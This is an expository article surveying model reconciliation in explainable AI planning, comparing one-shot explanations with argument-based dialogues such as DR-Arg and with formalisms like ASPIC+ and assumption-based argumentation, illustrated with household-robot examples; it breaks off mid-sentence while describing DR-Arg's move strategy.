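# Reconciling an AI agent's model with a person's through structured argument

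## One-shot model reconciliation and the reasons for a dialogue

An AI agent's decision can look wrong to a person whose model of the task differs from the agent's. Model reconciliation explains the decision by changing the person's model until the decision makes sense in it. The method comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Most versions compute the whole explanation and deliver it in a single message. A smaller body of work uses a dialogue, in which the agent and the person put forward and attack arguments under fixed rules. The explainer is the party whose decision needs explaining, and the explainee is the party who wants to understand it.

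### Definition and a small example

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the problem using the example of the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. To carry a block from one place to another, the Fetch plans four actions: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. Someone who does not know about the balance problem will think the tuck is unnecessary. Earlier planning systems would have justified the plan using the robot's own model, an approach Chakraborti and colleagues call a soliloquy.

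In planning, a model lists the facts that can hold, the available actions with their costs, preconditions and effects, the initial state and the goal. A plan is optimal in a model if it reaches the goal and no plan with a lower total cost does. A model reconciliation problem consists of a plan π, the agent's model A, in which π is optimal, and the person's model H, in which π usually is not. A solution is a set of changes to H, all consistent with A, that makes π optimal in H as well. In *On Model Reconciliation*, Dung and Son (2022) write the solution as a pair, with the elements to add to H and the elements to remove from it. For the Fetch robot, it is enough to add the precondition that moving requires a tucked arm. The person can then find no plan with a lower cost than the robot's.

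Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, restated the idea for logical formulas in general, not just plans, and the argument-based dialogues build on this version. A knowledge base is a finite set of formulas that represents what a party believes about the task. It is consistent if some assignment of true and false to the basic statements makes all its formulas true. It entails a formula φ, written KB ⊨ φ, if every assignment that makes all its formulas true also makes φ true. Equivalently, adding the negation of φ to the knowledge base makes it inconsistent.

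Let A and H now be the knowledge bases of the agent and the person, where A entails the decision φ and H does not. An explanation is a pair ⟨E⁺, E⁻⟩, with E⁺ drawn from A and E⁻ drawn from H, such that

(H ∪ E⁺) ∖ E⁻ ⊨ φ.

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, illustrate the definition with an agent that holds three formulas and a person who holds two:

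A = {a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ c}

H = {¬a, ¬a ∨ b}

For example, a could mean "the battery is low", b "the robot returns to its dock" and c "the warning light flashes". The formula ¬a ∨ b then means "if the battery is low, the robot returns to its dock". The decision in question is b. The person knows this rule but thinks the battery is not low, so H does not entail b. The explanation ⟨{a}, {¬a}⟩ adds that the battery is low and removes the belief that it is not. This leaves {a, ¬a ∨ b}, which entails b.

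The person has to remove ¬a when adding a, because keeping both would be inconsistent, and in classical logic every formula follows from an inconsistent set. The definition does not require the shortest explanation, so sending the rule about the warning light as well would satisfy it.

### Why the explanation is short

Chakraborti and colleagues also ask for explanations to be concise, because a larger explanation is harder for a person to work into their thinking. Sending the entire difference between the two models would be easy to compute and would always make the plan optimal in the person's model, but the difference can be very large. They therefore search for a "minimally complete explanation", the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal in that model. In four problems from BlocksWorld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks, the two models differed in ten places and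 the minimally complete explanations contained two or three changes. The search can be slow. On one BlocksWorld problem, it took about 18 seconds when the models had three differences and nearly two hours when they had ten.

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh likewise look for the smallest update that H needs. On the battery example, their algorithm would first remove from H a minimal set of formulas that clash with A, here ¬a. It would then test whether the rest of H, together with a candidate set of formulas from A, contradicts ¬b. The empty candidate fails this test, which means that any successful candidate must contain a. The candidate {a} passes, so the algorithm stops without using the rule about the warning light.

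A minimal explanation leaves every other difference between the models in place, so it can fail when the person later learns more about the robot's model. Suppose the person who now accepts the Fetch's plan finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but does not know that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan will then seem to lack a crouching step. Chakraborti and colleagues show that a two-part explanation, covering the lowered torso and the effect of tucking, would remain valid whatever else the person learned about the model. The shortest explanation is also not always unique. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users attach different value to updates that are equivalent in theory, so the number of changes is not enough to decide which explanation to send.

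### Two assumptions behind a single message

A one-shot explanation is a reconciling explanation that the agent computes and delivers in one message. In *DR-HAI*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) object to two assumptions behind most work of this kind: that the agent already has the person's model, and that one message is enough.

The definition above takes the person's model as an input, so the agent must have some version of it before it can compute anything. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that in practice the agent would have to learn this model, but assumed it was available so that they could focus on generating explanations. Dung and Son point out that a person may revise their model without the robot noticing. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), Besch, Mai and colleagues, who work with a wheelchair-mounted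 robot arm, call it unrealistic in their field to assume that the person's model is available. Users would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe, and the robot's own picture of the scene changes with what its cameras detect.

Defenders of one-shot explanation can reply that an approximate model of the person will do. The agent might build one from past interactions or, at worst, start from an empty model. It can also represent its uncertainty. In their work on probabilistic explanations, Vasileiou and colleagues attach a weight to each formula in the person's model and look for explanations that raise the probability of the decision. In one of their examples, the decision starts at a probability of 0.5. Sending a rule alone raises it to 0.55, and sending the rule with a fact raises it to 1. But that pair has a probability of only 0.09 in the person's model, so the person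 would probably not believe the explanation as it stands. The method therefore also looks for beliefs that the person would have to give up. This improves on a model without uncertainty, but the agent still needs the weights before it says anything.

Whether one message is enough depends partly on how accurate this estimate is. Suppose that in the battery example the person does not have the rule connecting a low battery to the dock, but the agent thinks they do. The agent sends the same explanation as before. The person now believes that the battery is low but still sees no reason for the robot to return to its dock. The agent cannot discover this from a one-shot explanation, whereas in a dialogue the person could ask what the battery has to do with returning to the dock.

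One-shot reconciliation would still be difficult even if the planner estimated the person's model perfectly. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the person can compute an optimal plan as well as the planner can, so the message supplies missing facts and leaves the reasoning to the person. In *DR-HAI*, Vasileiou and colleagues accept that a single message suits simple tasks and people who need a quick answer. They expect it to fail when the task is complex and the two models differ greatly, and they test this in a user study.

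One-shot work usually also assumes that the agent's model is correct. Besch and colleagues drop this assumption. When their robot explains that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply "But the drawer is actually closed!" and the system corrects the robot's model. DR-HAI and its 2024 successor, DR-Arg, are meant only to make the explainer's reasoning clear to the explainee, whether or not that reasoning is right.

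### Kinds of dialogue

A dialogue needs a protocol, a set of rules for which moves a participant may make at each point, what each move changes and when the exchange ends. It usually also needs commitment stores, which are public records of what each party has said. Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, describe a typical arrangement for arguments between two parties. Claiming a statement adds it to the speaker's store, and retracting it removes it. Presenting an argument adds its premises and conclusion, while asking "why?" adds nothing. Commitments are public, so they need not match what a participant privately believes.

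The right protocol depends on the purpose of the dialogue. In 1995 the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue: persuasion, inquiry, information-seeking, negotiation, deliberation and eristic dialogue (roughly, a quarrel). Each type has its own starting situation, aims for the participants and overall goal. Walton describes the types as normative models that real conversations need not match exactly. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) notes that a conversation can also change type partway through. The table compares the three types closest to explanation with dialectical reconciliation, the type that DR-HAI introduced.

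| Type | Starting situation | Participants' aims | Goal of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | Persuade the other party | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | Find and verify evidence | Prove or disprove a claim |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Obtain the information | Transfer of knowledge |
| Dialectical reconciliation | The decision does not follow from the explainee's picture of the explainer | Understand the decision, or make it understandable | The explainee sees why the explainer decided as it did |

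Reconciliation resembles information-seeking in that one party knows more than the other about the subject. *Interrogating the Black Box* (2021) points out that information-seeking is the only dialogue type in Walton and Krabbe's scheme with this asymmetry. In its simplest form, however, information-seeking gives the explainee no chance to object.

Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the difference by running one disagreement under three protocols. The explainer has an argument for a claim c, and the explainee has an argument against it. In the persuasion dialogue, the two sides assert and challenge for eight moves, then the explainer gives up without changing the explainee's mind. In the information-seeking dialogue, the explainee asks about c, hears the premises and accepts them one at a time, without ever mentioning the argument against c. In the DR-Arg dialogue, the explainee raises that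 argument, the explainer answers it, and the explainee questions the answer. This is a single example that uses simple protocols from earlier work. The persuasion system that Arioua and Croitoru describe also lets participants answer one argument with another and return to earlier points, so reconciliation differs from persuasion more clearly in its goal than in how rich the exchange is.

Choosing the wrong type of dialogue causes practical problems. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals for deliberation, and conflicting interests perhaps for negotiation. Systems that put every disagreement through a fixed number of debate rounds treat these cases alike and have no principled way to tell when a conversation has achieved its purpose.

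### Understanding without agreement

In dialectical reconciliation, the explainee should come to understand the decision but may still disagree with it. In DR-Arg, the explainee's knowledge base represents what they think the explainer knows, rather than their own beliefs about the world. When this knowledge base comes to entail the decision, the explainee can see how the decision follows from what the explainer holds, but may still think the explainer is mistaken. In the running example, a home robot called Roomie reports being disconnected from the internet, and the user should come to understand why Roomie concluded this, even if it is in fact connected. The 2023 version called the closing move "agree-to-disagree", and the 2024 version renamed it "understand".

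This separation is harder to maintain in practice. Someone who tells a robot "but the drawer is closed" is most naturally talking about the drawer, not correcting their own idea of what the robot believes. *DR-HAI* itself describes argumentation as a way for the participants to express conflicting views. Anyone designing such a dialogue has to decide how to interpret these objections. Stating the robot's belief answers the objection if the person means "I thought you believed otherwise", but not if they mean "you are wrong", in which case the robot may need to change its own model.

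There are good reasons not to use agreement as the measure of success. Mirsky and colleagues note that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't show what the recommendation was based on. People may also rank values differently without either side having made an error. But understanding is harder to observe than agreement, and an agent's explanation does not necessarily improve anyone's understanding.

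### Origins

The dialogue side of this work goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who in 1970 and 1971 treated dialogue as a game with permitted moves. Fabrizio Macagno traces Walton's formal models of 1984 to Hamblin's theory and to work by Else Barth and Krabbe. Walton later proposed CE, a minimal system for explanatory dialogue. The explainer states something both parties accept as true, and the explainee asks for an explanation. The explainer offers one or admits to having none, and the explainee can then ask for more or say they understand.

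Arioua and Croitoru formalized CE in 2015 and extended it so that participants could return to earlier points and switch to an argument about the explanation itself. They also added a store of statements that the explainee did not yet understand. They counted a dialogue as successful when this store was empty, but conceded that this could not guarantee real understanding. CE explains only what both parties already accept, whereas in a reconciliation dialogue the explainee's knowledge base may at first entail the opposite of the decision.

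Model reconciliation began separately, in planning, with the 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues. They already mentioned that a person might negotiate over an explanation in further dialogue. In 2022, Dung and Son built a dialogue for plans in which the robot makes proposals and the person responds. The following year, DR-HAI brought the two lines of research together, using Hamblin's games for the structure of the dialogue and formal arguments for its content. DR-Arg, the revised version, appeared in 2024 at KR, a conference on knowledge representation and reasoning. Arguments in DR-Arg are deductive, meaning that the premises must be consistent and the claim must follow from them in classical logic.

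## Choosing a formalism for the arguments

Anyone who builds a reconciliation dialogue first has to decide what counts as an argument and when two arguments conflict. This choice determines which objections the explainee can raise and how much computation each reply takes. DR-Arg uses deductive argumentation rather than ASPIC+, a more general framework that also handles rules with exceptions and preferences between arguments. Both are forms of structured argumentation, in which an argument's premises and claim are explicit.

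### Deductive arguments in DR-Arg

DR-Arg's definition of an argument comes from the deductive argumentation of Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter. As Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, state it, an argument for a claim φ from a knowledge base KB is a pair ⟨Γ, φ⟩ that meets four conditions:

- Γ is a subset of KB.
- Γ entails φ.
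- Γ is consistent.
- No smaller subset of Γ entails φ.

In the battery example, the premises "the battery is low" and "if the battery is low, the robot returns to its dock" form an argument for "the robot returns to its dock". Adding the rule about the warning light would break the fourth condition. The third condition rules out arguments from contradictory premises.

Two arguments ⟨Γ₁, φ₁⟩ and ⟨Γ₂, φ₂⟩ are counterarguments to each other if their premises cannot all be true together:

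Γ₁ ∪ Γ₂ ⊨ ⊥

where ⊥ stands for a statement that is always false. The condition mentions only premises, but it also covers contradictory claims, because premises that entail contradictory claims are jointly inconsistent. In the example that Vasileiou and colleagues work through, the explainer argues for c from a, b and the rule a ∧ b → c. The explainee argues for ¬c from e and e → ¬c. No premise on one side is the negation of a premise on the other, yet the five formulas are inconsistent.

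This kind of conflict is symmetric, so if one argument is a counterargument to another, the second is also a counterargument to the first. The definition doesn't determine which of them wins. That is enough for DR-Arg, because the explainee only has to understand the decision, but a system that has to settle who is right needs an additional mechanism.

### Arguments and attacks in ASPIC+

ASPIC+ grew out of a 2004–2007 European research project that tried to bring together the main approaches to structured argumentation. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes it as a framework for specifying systems, not a system in itself. It rests on the view that people can reasonably support a claim with grounds that do not guarantee it. An argument can therefore fail at a step of reasoning as well as at a premise.

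To use ASPIC+, a designer supplies the following:

- a logical language with negation;
- strict rules, written φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, whose conclusion must hold if the conditions do;
- defeasible rules, written φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ, whose conclusion normally holds but may have exceptions;
- names for the defeasible rules, so that an argument can claim that a particular rule does not apply;
- a knowledge base divided into axioms, which nobody can attack, and ordinary premises, which are open to attack;
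- a preference ordering over arguments.

The rules are steps of inference, not formulas in the knowledge base. They may be general patterns of logic or domain-specific rules, such as "if the app shows the robot as connected, the robot is normally online".

The simplest argument is a single item from the knowledge base. If A₁, …, Aₙ are arguments and a strict or defeasible rule leads from their conclusions to ψ, applying that rule gives a new argument for ψ. The result is a tree with premises at the leaves and the final conclusion at the root. Each intermediate step is itself an argument, called a subargument.

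One argument can attack another in three ways. Suppose the owner of a household robot says, "The app says connected, so you are online." The robot could give any of these replies:

| Attack | What it targets | Example of a reply | Can a preference block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An ordinary premise | "The app does not say connected." | Yes |
| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible rule | "My license has expired, so I am offline." | Yes |
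| Undercutting | The use of a defeasible rule | "The app is outdated." | No |

An argument cannot attack a strict step or its conclusion directly. Someone who accepts the conditions of a strict rule has to accept its conclusion, so any disagreement must be with an earlier part of the argument.

An attack that succeeds is called a defeat. An undermining or rebutting attack succeeds unless the attacker is strictly weaker than the subargument it targets. An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of preferences.

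The designer chooses how to compare arguments, and two standard methods start from a ranking of the premises and rules. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules used in each argument, and compares the premises only if there are no such rules. The weakest-link principle compares all the uncertain premises and defeasible rules. Suppose the robot infers from an error code that its license has expired, and from the expired license that it is offline. The first rule is less reliable than the owner's rule about the app, and the second is more reliable. If nobody disputes the error code or the app's message, the robot's argument wins under the last-link principle and the owner's wins under the weakest-link principle. The weakest-link principle suits factual reasoning like this, since doubt about an early step carries over to the conclusion. Defenders of the last-link principle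 mainly have legal and other normative rules in mind.

### Which arguments stand

ASPIC+ applies Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory to its arguments and defeats. The theory treats arguments as points in a graph and defeats as arrows between them. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member defeats another. A set defends an argument X if each argument that defeats X is defeated by a member of the set. A conflict-free set is admissible if it defends all its members, and an admissible set is complete if it contains every argument it defends.

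Each semantics selects certain sets of arguments, called extensions. The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. For a finite graph, a program can build it by starting with the arguments that nothing defeats, adding the arguments they defend, and repeating until nothing changes. A preferred extension is a complete set that no larger complete set contains, and a graph may have several. An argument is sceptically justified if it belongs to every extension under the chosen semantics, and credulously justified if it belongs to at least one.

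Suppose the owner argues that the robot is online because the app shows it as online, and the robot argues that it is offline because its license has expired. If neither argument is stronger, each defeats the other. The grounded extension then contains neither argument, and there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument. If the robot adds a second argument, that the app is outdated, this undercuts and defeats the owner's argument and so defends the robot's first one. Under both semantics, the only extension then consists of the robot's two arguments.

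### The rationality postulates

An extension can defend itself against every attack and still make no sense as a set of beliefs. In 2007 Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed four requirements, known as the rationality postulates:

- Closure under subarguments: an extension that contains an argument also contains its subarguments.
- Strict closure: any conclusion that follows by strict rules from the conclusions of an extension is itself a conclusion of that extension.
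- Direct consistency: an extension never supports both a formula and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction appears even after applying all the strict rules.

Modgil and Prakken stress that ASPIC+ lets designers choose their rules and premises, but that some choices break these postulates. Closure under subarguments always holds. The consistency postulates hold under three conditions: the axioms and strict rules produce no contradiction, the strict rules are closed under transposition or contraposition, and the preference ordering is "reasonable". Transposition means that a designer who includes the strict rule p → q also includes ¬q → ¬p. Contraposition extends this requirement to whole chains of strict reasoning. A reasonable ordering never ranks a fallible argument above one built only from axioms and strict rules, and never treats an argument as stronger or weaker because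 of added strict steps alone. Both the last-link and the weakest-link orderings qualify.

The condition on transposition is easy to overlook. Suppose a designer writes these rules for the robot:

app says connected ⇒ online

license expired ⇒ blocked

online → not blocked

The second rule ranks above the first, and the designer uses the last-link principle. The owner's argument for "not blocked" attacks the robot's argument for "blocked" but does not defeat it because it is weaker. The robot's argument cannot attack the owner's, because "not blocked" comes from a strict rule. Both arguments therefore stand, and the system accepts that the robot is both blocked and not blocked. Adding the transposed rule, blocked → not online, gives the robot an argument against "online". This new argument defeats the owner's and removes the contradiction.

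Including all of classical logic in the strict rules creates a different problem. Arguments for "online" and "not online" could then be combined to derive any statement, such as "the battery is not low", and the result could attack an unrelated argument about the battery. In 2016, Diana Grooters and Henry Prakken proposed a variant that avoids this by applying strict rules only to consistent sets of formulas and not allowing one strict rule to be applied directly after another.

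Deductive arguments do not have this problem, because their premises must be consistent. But DR-Arg's symmetric definition of conflict would break the postulates if a designer used it directly in Dung's theory. One example uses the formulas "the app is current", "the license is valid" and "the app is not current or the license is not valid". Any two of them are consistent, so the three one-premise arguments do not conflict with each other. Each has a counterargument built from the other two formulas, but since conflict is symmetric, each argument also defeats its own attackers. The three arguments can therefore all belong to one preferred extension, though their claims cannot all be true. *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds* (van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil, 2025) avoids such violations by letting an argument attack only an individual premise.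 DR-Arg never computes extensions, so this problem does not affect it, but a designer who wants it to decide which claims are acceptable would have to change its definition of conflict.

### The outdated app in both formalisms

A short version of DR-Arg's motivating scenario shows the main difference between the formalisms. The robot is offline. Its owner argues, "The app shows you as connected, so you are online," and the robot replies that the app is outdated.

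In ASPIC+, the owner's argument uses a defeasible rule, which the designer names d:

d: app says connected ⇒ online

The robot's reply uses another rule:

app is outdated ⇒ d does not apply

The robot's reply undercuts the owner's argument by removing the owner's reason for thinking the robot is online. The robot does not have to deny that the app shows "connected", and it has not yet argued that it is offline. The conflict is one-way, because the owner's conclusion, "online", does not contradict anything in the reply. To answer, the owner would need a new argument, for example that the app updated itself this morning.

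In the deductive version, the owner's premises have to entail the claim. The obvious choice is {app, app → online}, where app stands for "the app says connected" and the arrow is now an ordinary "if … then" inside a formula. But "the app is outdated" is consistent with both premises, so it is not a counterargument. The robot could reject the rule, but in classical logic the negation of app → online is equivalent to app ∧ ¬online. The robot would then be asserting that it is offline, which is more than it meant to say.

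The usual solution is an extra premise, here called ok, for "the app is working normally". The two arguments become:

Owner: ⟨{app, ok, app ∧ ok → online}, online⟩

Robot: ⟨{outdated, outdated → ¬ok}, ¬ok⟩

The premises are now inconsistent, so the robot's reply counts as a counterargument. But the owner never said that the app was working normally. Whoever translates the owner's sentence into logic has to anticipate that the rule may have exceptions and add this premise. This is not much more work than naming the rule in ASPIC+, and one premise can cover many exceptions.

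Because deductive conflict is symmetric, the owner can also derive ¬outdated from ok and the robot's own rule, outdated → ¬ok. In other words, "The app is working normally, so it cannot be outdated." This argument is deductively valid, but most people would say that it ignores the robot's point. A designer can block it by ranking assumptions such as ok below reported facts, although DR-Arg does not use rankings to settle conflicts.

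Modgil and Prakken mention a broader objection, that replacing defeasible rules with deductive ones can give counterintuitive results, because classical "if … then" statements always permit contraposition. Men usually have no beard, but it does not follow that someone with a beard is usually not a man. As assumptions multiply, the designer also has to settle more conflicts by ranking them. If the robot knows the app's version only from a log file, then "the log file is correct" becomes another assumption, and the owner can argue that, since the app works normally, the log must be wrong. The designer then has to rank one assumption above the other, and may not have a clear reason for the choice.

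An advantage of the deductive version is that it uses only one kind of inference and reduces every disagreement to a set of formulas that cannot all be true. It also uses the same logic as one-shot reconciliation, so researchers can run both methods on the same knowledge bases. It suits tasks whose rules have no real exceptions, such as planning with a model in which an action either has a precondition or does not. ASPIC+ suits diagnosis, testimony and rules of thumb better. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that deductive argumentation and propositional logic may be too limited for complex real-world domains.

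The two formalisms are also closer than the example may suggest. A designer can build a classical version of ASPIC+ by leaving out axioms and defeasible rules, taking every valid classical inference as a strict rule, and requiring premises to be consistent and minimal. All attacks are then undermining attacks, and the designer can add a preference ordering.

### Assumption-based and abstract argumentation

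Assumption-based argumentation, or ABA, is a simpler alternative in which every attack targets an assumption. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) defines an ABA framework by a language, a set of rules, a set of assumptions, and one or more contraries for each assumption. Facts are rules without conditions. An argument uses rules to derive a claim from a set of assumptions, and it attacks another argument if its claim is a contrary of one of that argument's assumptions.

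In the robot example, ok would be an assumption with "the app is outdated" as its contrary. The owner's argument for "online" rests on ok, so the robot attacks it by stating as a fact that the app is outdated. The designer has to write down the extra assumption, as in the deductive version. But the attack runs in one direction, as in ASPIC+, because the robot's argument uses no assumptions and so nothing can attack it.

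ASPIC+ generalizes ABA. In the other direction, Dung and Phan Minh Thang showed in 2014 how to translate a restricted form of ASPIC+, without preferences or a separate knowledge base, into ABA. Each defeasible rule becomes an ordinary rule with the added assumptions that the rule applies and that nothing shows its conclusion to be false. Whether all of ASPIC+ can be translated into ABA was still an open question when Modgil and Prakken reviewed it.

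Fan and Toni chose ABA for dialogues partly because programs can already compute its acceptable claims with proven methods, and they used these methods to prove their dialogues sound. Participants in their dialogues contribute single rules, assumptions and contraries, so two parties can build one argument together. Toni also co-wrote the DR-Arg paper, which lists ABA among the formalisms to try next.

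Abstract argumentation uses only Dung's graph, which leaves out what the arguments contain. For the robot dispute, the graph has three points and a few arrows. A person could learn from it that one argument defeats another, but not that the dispute concerns an app and a license. The person also couldn't ask why a premise holds, because the graph contains no premises. Vasileiou and colleagues chose a structured formalism for this reason, arguing that a system that explains decisions to people has to express the content of its arguments and use it to generate new ones. Fan and Toni add that in an abstract dialogue, someone has to work out the arguments and attacks beforehand, or each participant has to do it alone. ASPIC+ and ABA both still use the graph to work out which arguments stand.

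### The cost of generating arguments

A program that argues deductively has to find premises that entail a claim and check that they are consistent and minimal. Most implementations do this with a single search for a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), which is an inconsistent set of formulas that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. To find an argument for φ, the program adds ¬φ to the knowledge base and looks for a MUS that contains ¬φ. The other formulas in the MUS are the premises.

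In the battery example, the agent's knowledge base is {a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ c} and the claim is b. Adding ¬b gives the MUS {a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬b}. Removing ¬b leaves {a, ¬a ∨ b}, the argument from before. These premises entail b because they are inconsistent with ¬b. They are consistent and minimal because removing anything from a MUS makes it consistent. The same method produces counterarguments. The program combines its own knowledge base with the other party's premises, finds a MUS that draws on both, and uses its part of the MUS as the premises of its reply.

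In the worst case, this takes a lot of computation. Deciding whether a set of propositional formulas entails a claim is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. Van Berkel and colleagues place the check for minimality in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one step above NP. In first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", entailment is undecidable, so no program can settle every case.

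Modern solvers often do much better than the worst case. On a laptop, Vasileiou and colleagues used a MUS-based method to generate arguments from random knowledge bases, simulating both participants. With about 200 formulas, dialogues of 9 to 21 moves took at most 0.05 seconds. With 20,000 formulas, nine moves took about 22 seconds. With 800,000, dialogues of 402 to 556 moves took between 12 and 15 minutes. The times did not grow smoothly, and at 6,000 formulas one setting averaged 8 seconds for 57 moves and another 113 seconds for 87. Random formulas may be easier or harder than a real robot's model, so a designer should time the search on the actual task.

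ASPIC+ can take less computation if its rules are specific to the domain, because a program then builds arguments by chaining rules. This advantage disappears if the strict rules include all of classical logic, because the program then has to solve the same entailment problems as before. Defeasible arguments in ASPIC+ also do not have to be minimal, and sometimes should not be, because extra information can strengthen them. For example, a rule about observations made in ideal conditions is more reliable than one about observations in general.

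### Dialogues built on ASPIC+

ASPIC+ already has dialogue systems, mostly for persuasion. Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences* defines a dialogue in which a proponent and an opponent can present an argument, ask why a statement holds, concede a statement, or argue that one argument is stronger than another. Their moves build up a shared ASPIC+ theory, and the rules do not refer to their private beliefs.

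The fourth type of move lets speakers argue about which arguments to prefer. In Modgil's example, one speaker says that London will be dry because CNN forecast sunshine, and the other says it will be wet because the BBC forecast rain. The first speaker argues that CNN is statistically more accurate. The second replies that the BBC is more trustworthy, and the first answers that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. To evaluate this exchange, Modgil extends Dung's theory so that an argument can attack an attack. The argument about accuracy cancels the BBC argument's attack on the CNN argument, and the last reply protects the accuracy argument from the one about trustworthiness, so the forecast of dry weather stands.

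Arguing about preferences also solves a problem with "why?" questions. Answering one adds a step beneath an earlier argument. Under the weakest-link principle, this step can weaken the argument, so that an attack that succeeded earlier in the dialogue should not have been allowed. Systems with fixed preferences usually avoid this by assuming that added support never weakens an argument, which excludes the weakest-link principle. Modgil's system instead lets participants argue about the strength of the extended argument. Modgil also defines a second way to determine the outcome, from the pattern of answered and unanswered moves, but only conjectures that, under further restrictions on the moves, it agrees with the first.

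The dialectical version of classical argumentation that van Berkel and colleagues study is meant for reasoners with limited computing power. It drops the checks for consistency and minimality and does not assume that a reasoner can find every argument. It divides an argument's premises into those the speaker is committed to and those the speaker merely supposes because the other side has stated them. An opponent can show that someone's premises are inconsistent by supposing only those premises and deriving a contradiction. The approach still satisfies the consistency and closure postulates. It also prevents unrelated information from changing a conclusion, provided that the proof method excludes irrelevant premises or that such premises never make an argument stronger.

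Researchers have applied the same distinction to ASPIC+. Modgil calls the result Dialectical ASPIC+ in the tutorial slides *The ASPIC+ Framework for Structured Argumentation*. It would suit explanatory dialogue. DR-Arg already lets the explainee use the explainer's stated premises in a counterargument, but it does not record which premises the explainee is using only for the sake of argument.

*ABDA-NL* (2026) lets a user play an argument game in natural language against a system that uses grounded semantics and is built on ASPIC−. This close variant of ASPIC+ allows an argument to rebut the conclusion of a strict rule if the reasoning behind it is defeasible. In 2014, Caminada and colleagues gave an example that shows why this matters. John says that Bob will attend two conferences, and Mary replies that Bob's budget covers only one trip. Under ASPIC+'s rules, Mary cannot attack the combined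 claim "Bob will attend both". She has to argue that Bob will miss one particular conference because he is going to the other, though she doesn't know which he will choose. An empirical study found the less restricted form of rebuttal closer to how people evaluate arguments. However, ASPIC− guarantees the consistency and closure postulates only under grounded semantics, and they can fail under preferred semantics.

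*Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) uses a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent to show why a formula is acceptable under a given semantics. The dialogue explains the outcome of the reasoning but is not designed to identify where the person's model differs. In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil proposes argument-based dialogue as a way for people and AI systems to reason together and to keep AI actions in line with human values. This aim is wider than reconciliation.

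No ASPIC+ system appears to have been built for model reconciliation with people. Dung and Son's dialogue for plans uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, instead.

An ASPIC+ version would need a new definition of success. In DR-Arg, an explanation succeeds if the explainee's knowledge base entails the decision. The natural replacement would be to require that the decision be a justified conclusion of the explainee's ASPIC+ theory. But new information can make a conclusion no longer justified. If the robot explains that it is offline because a status check found an expired license, and later mentions that the status check is unreliable, the second statement undercuts the first. Adding the explainer's arguments could therefore make the decision less understandable, so the system would have to choose which ones to present.

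## Writing the rules of the dialogue

Besides a definition of arguments, a dialogue needs a protocol that specifies who may present one and when. DR-Arg's protocol is short enough to give in full.

### The moves of DR-Arg

The explainee opens with a query about a decision. The two parties then take turns, making one move per turn. Neither can see the other's knowledge base, but both can read both commitment stores. Vasileiou and colleagues define four types of move, and all except "understand" are about a particular formula φ:

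| Move | Who can make it | When it is allowed | What it adds to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query φ | Explainee | The explainer has stated φ, the explainee has not queried φ before, and the explainee's knowledge base does not entail φ | The query |
| Support φ | Explainer | The explainee queried φ in the previous turn, and the explainer has an argument for φ that it has not used | The argument |
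| Refute φ | Either | The other party has stated φ, and the speaker has a counterargument to φ that they have not used | The counterargument |
| Understand | Either | The speaker can make no other move | A record of the move |

A party has stated a formula if they have used it as a premise or claim in one of their arguments. The opening query is an exception, since the explainer has not yet stated anything. Everything the explainee queries becomes part of the topic of the dialogue, so querying a premise adds to what the explainer must make understandable. The framework assumes that the explainer's knowledge base entails whatever the explainee queries.

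The 2024 paper gives conflicting versions of the last condition on queries in its prose and its table of rules. The version above fits the purpose of a query, which is to ask about something the explainee cannot yet derive. The 2023 version also allows a query when the explainee's knowledge base entails ¬φ, but this is redundant because a consistent knowledge base that entails ¬φ does not entail φ.

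The explainer supports a claim using only its own knowledge base, but a party can refute a claim by combining their own knowledge base with anything in the other party's commitment store. The explainee can therefore reason "you told me a, and a together with what I thought you knew rules out f", without having believed a beforehand. This matters because objections to someone else's reasoning often start from what that person has just said.

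This kind of borrowing is older than DR-Arg. In *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002) let each agent argue from its own beliefs and the other's commitments. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024) treats building one argument from several parties' knowledge as a mark of inquiry, in contrast to persuasion, where each party builds its own. It adds that participants in an inquiry should also be able to attack their own arguments, because the aim is to find the truth. DR-Arg allows borrowing but lets a party refute only what the other has stated.

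These rules often leave a party with several legal moves. A strategy chooses between them, and DR-Arg uses a fixed order of priority:

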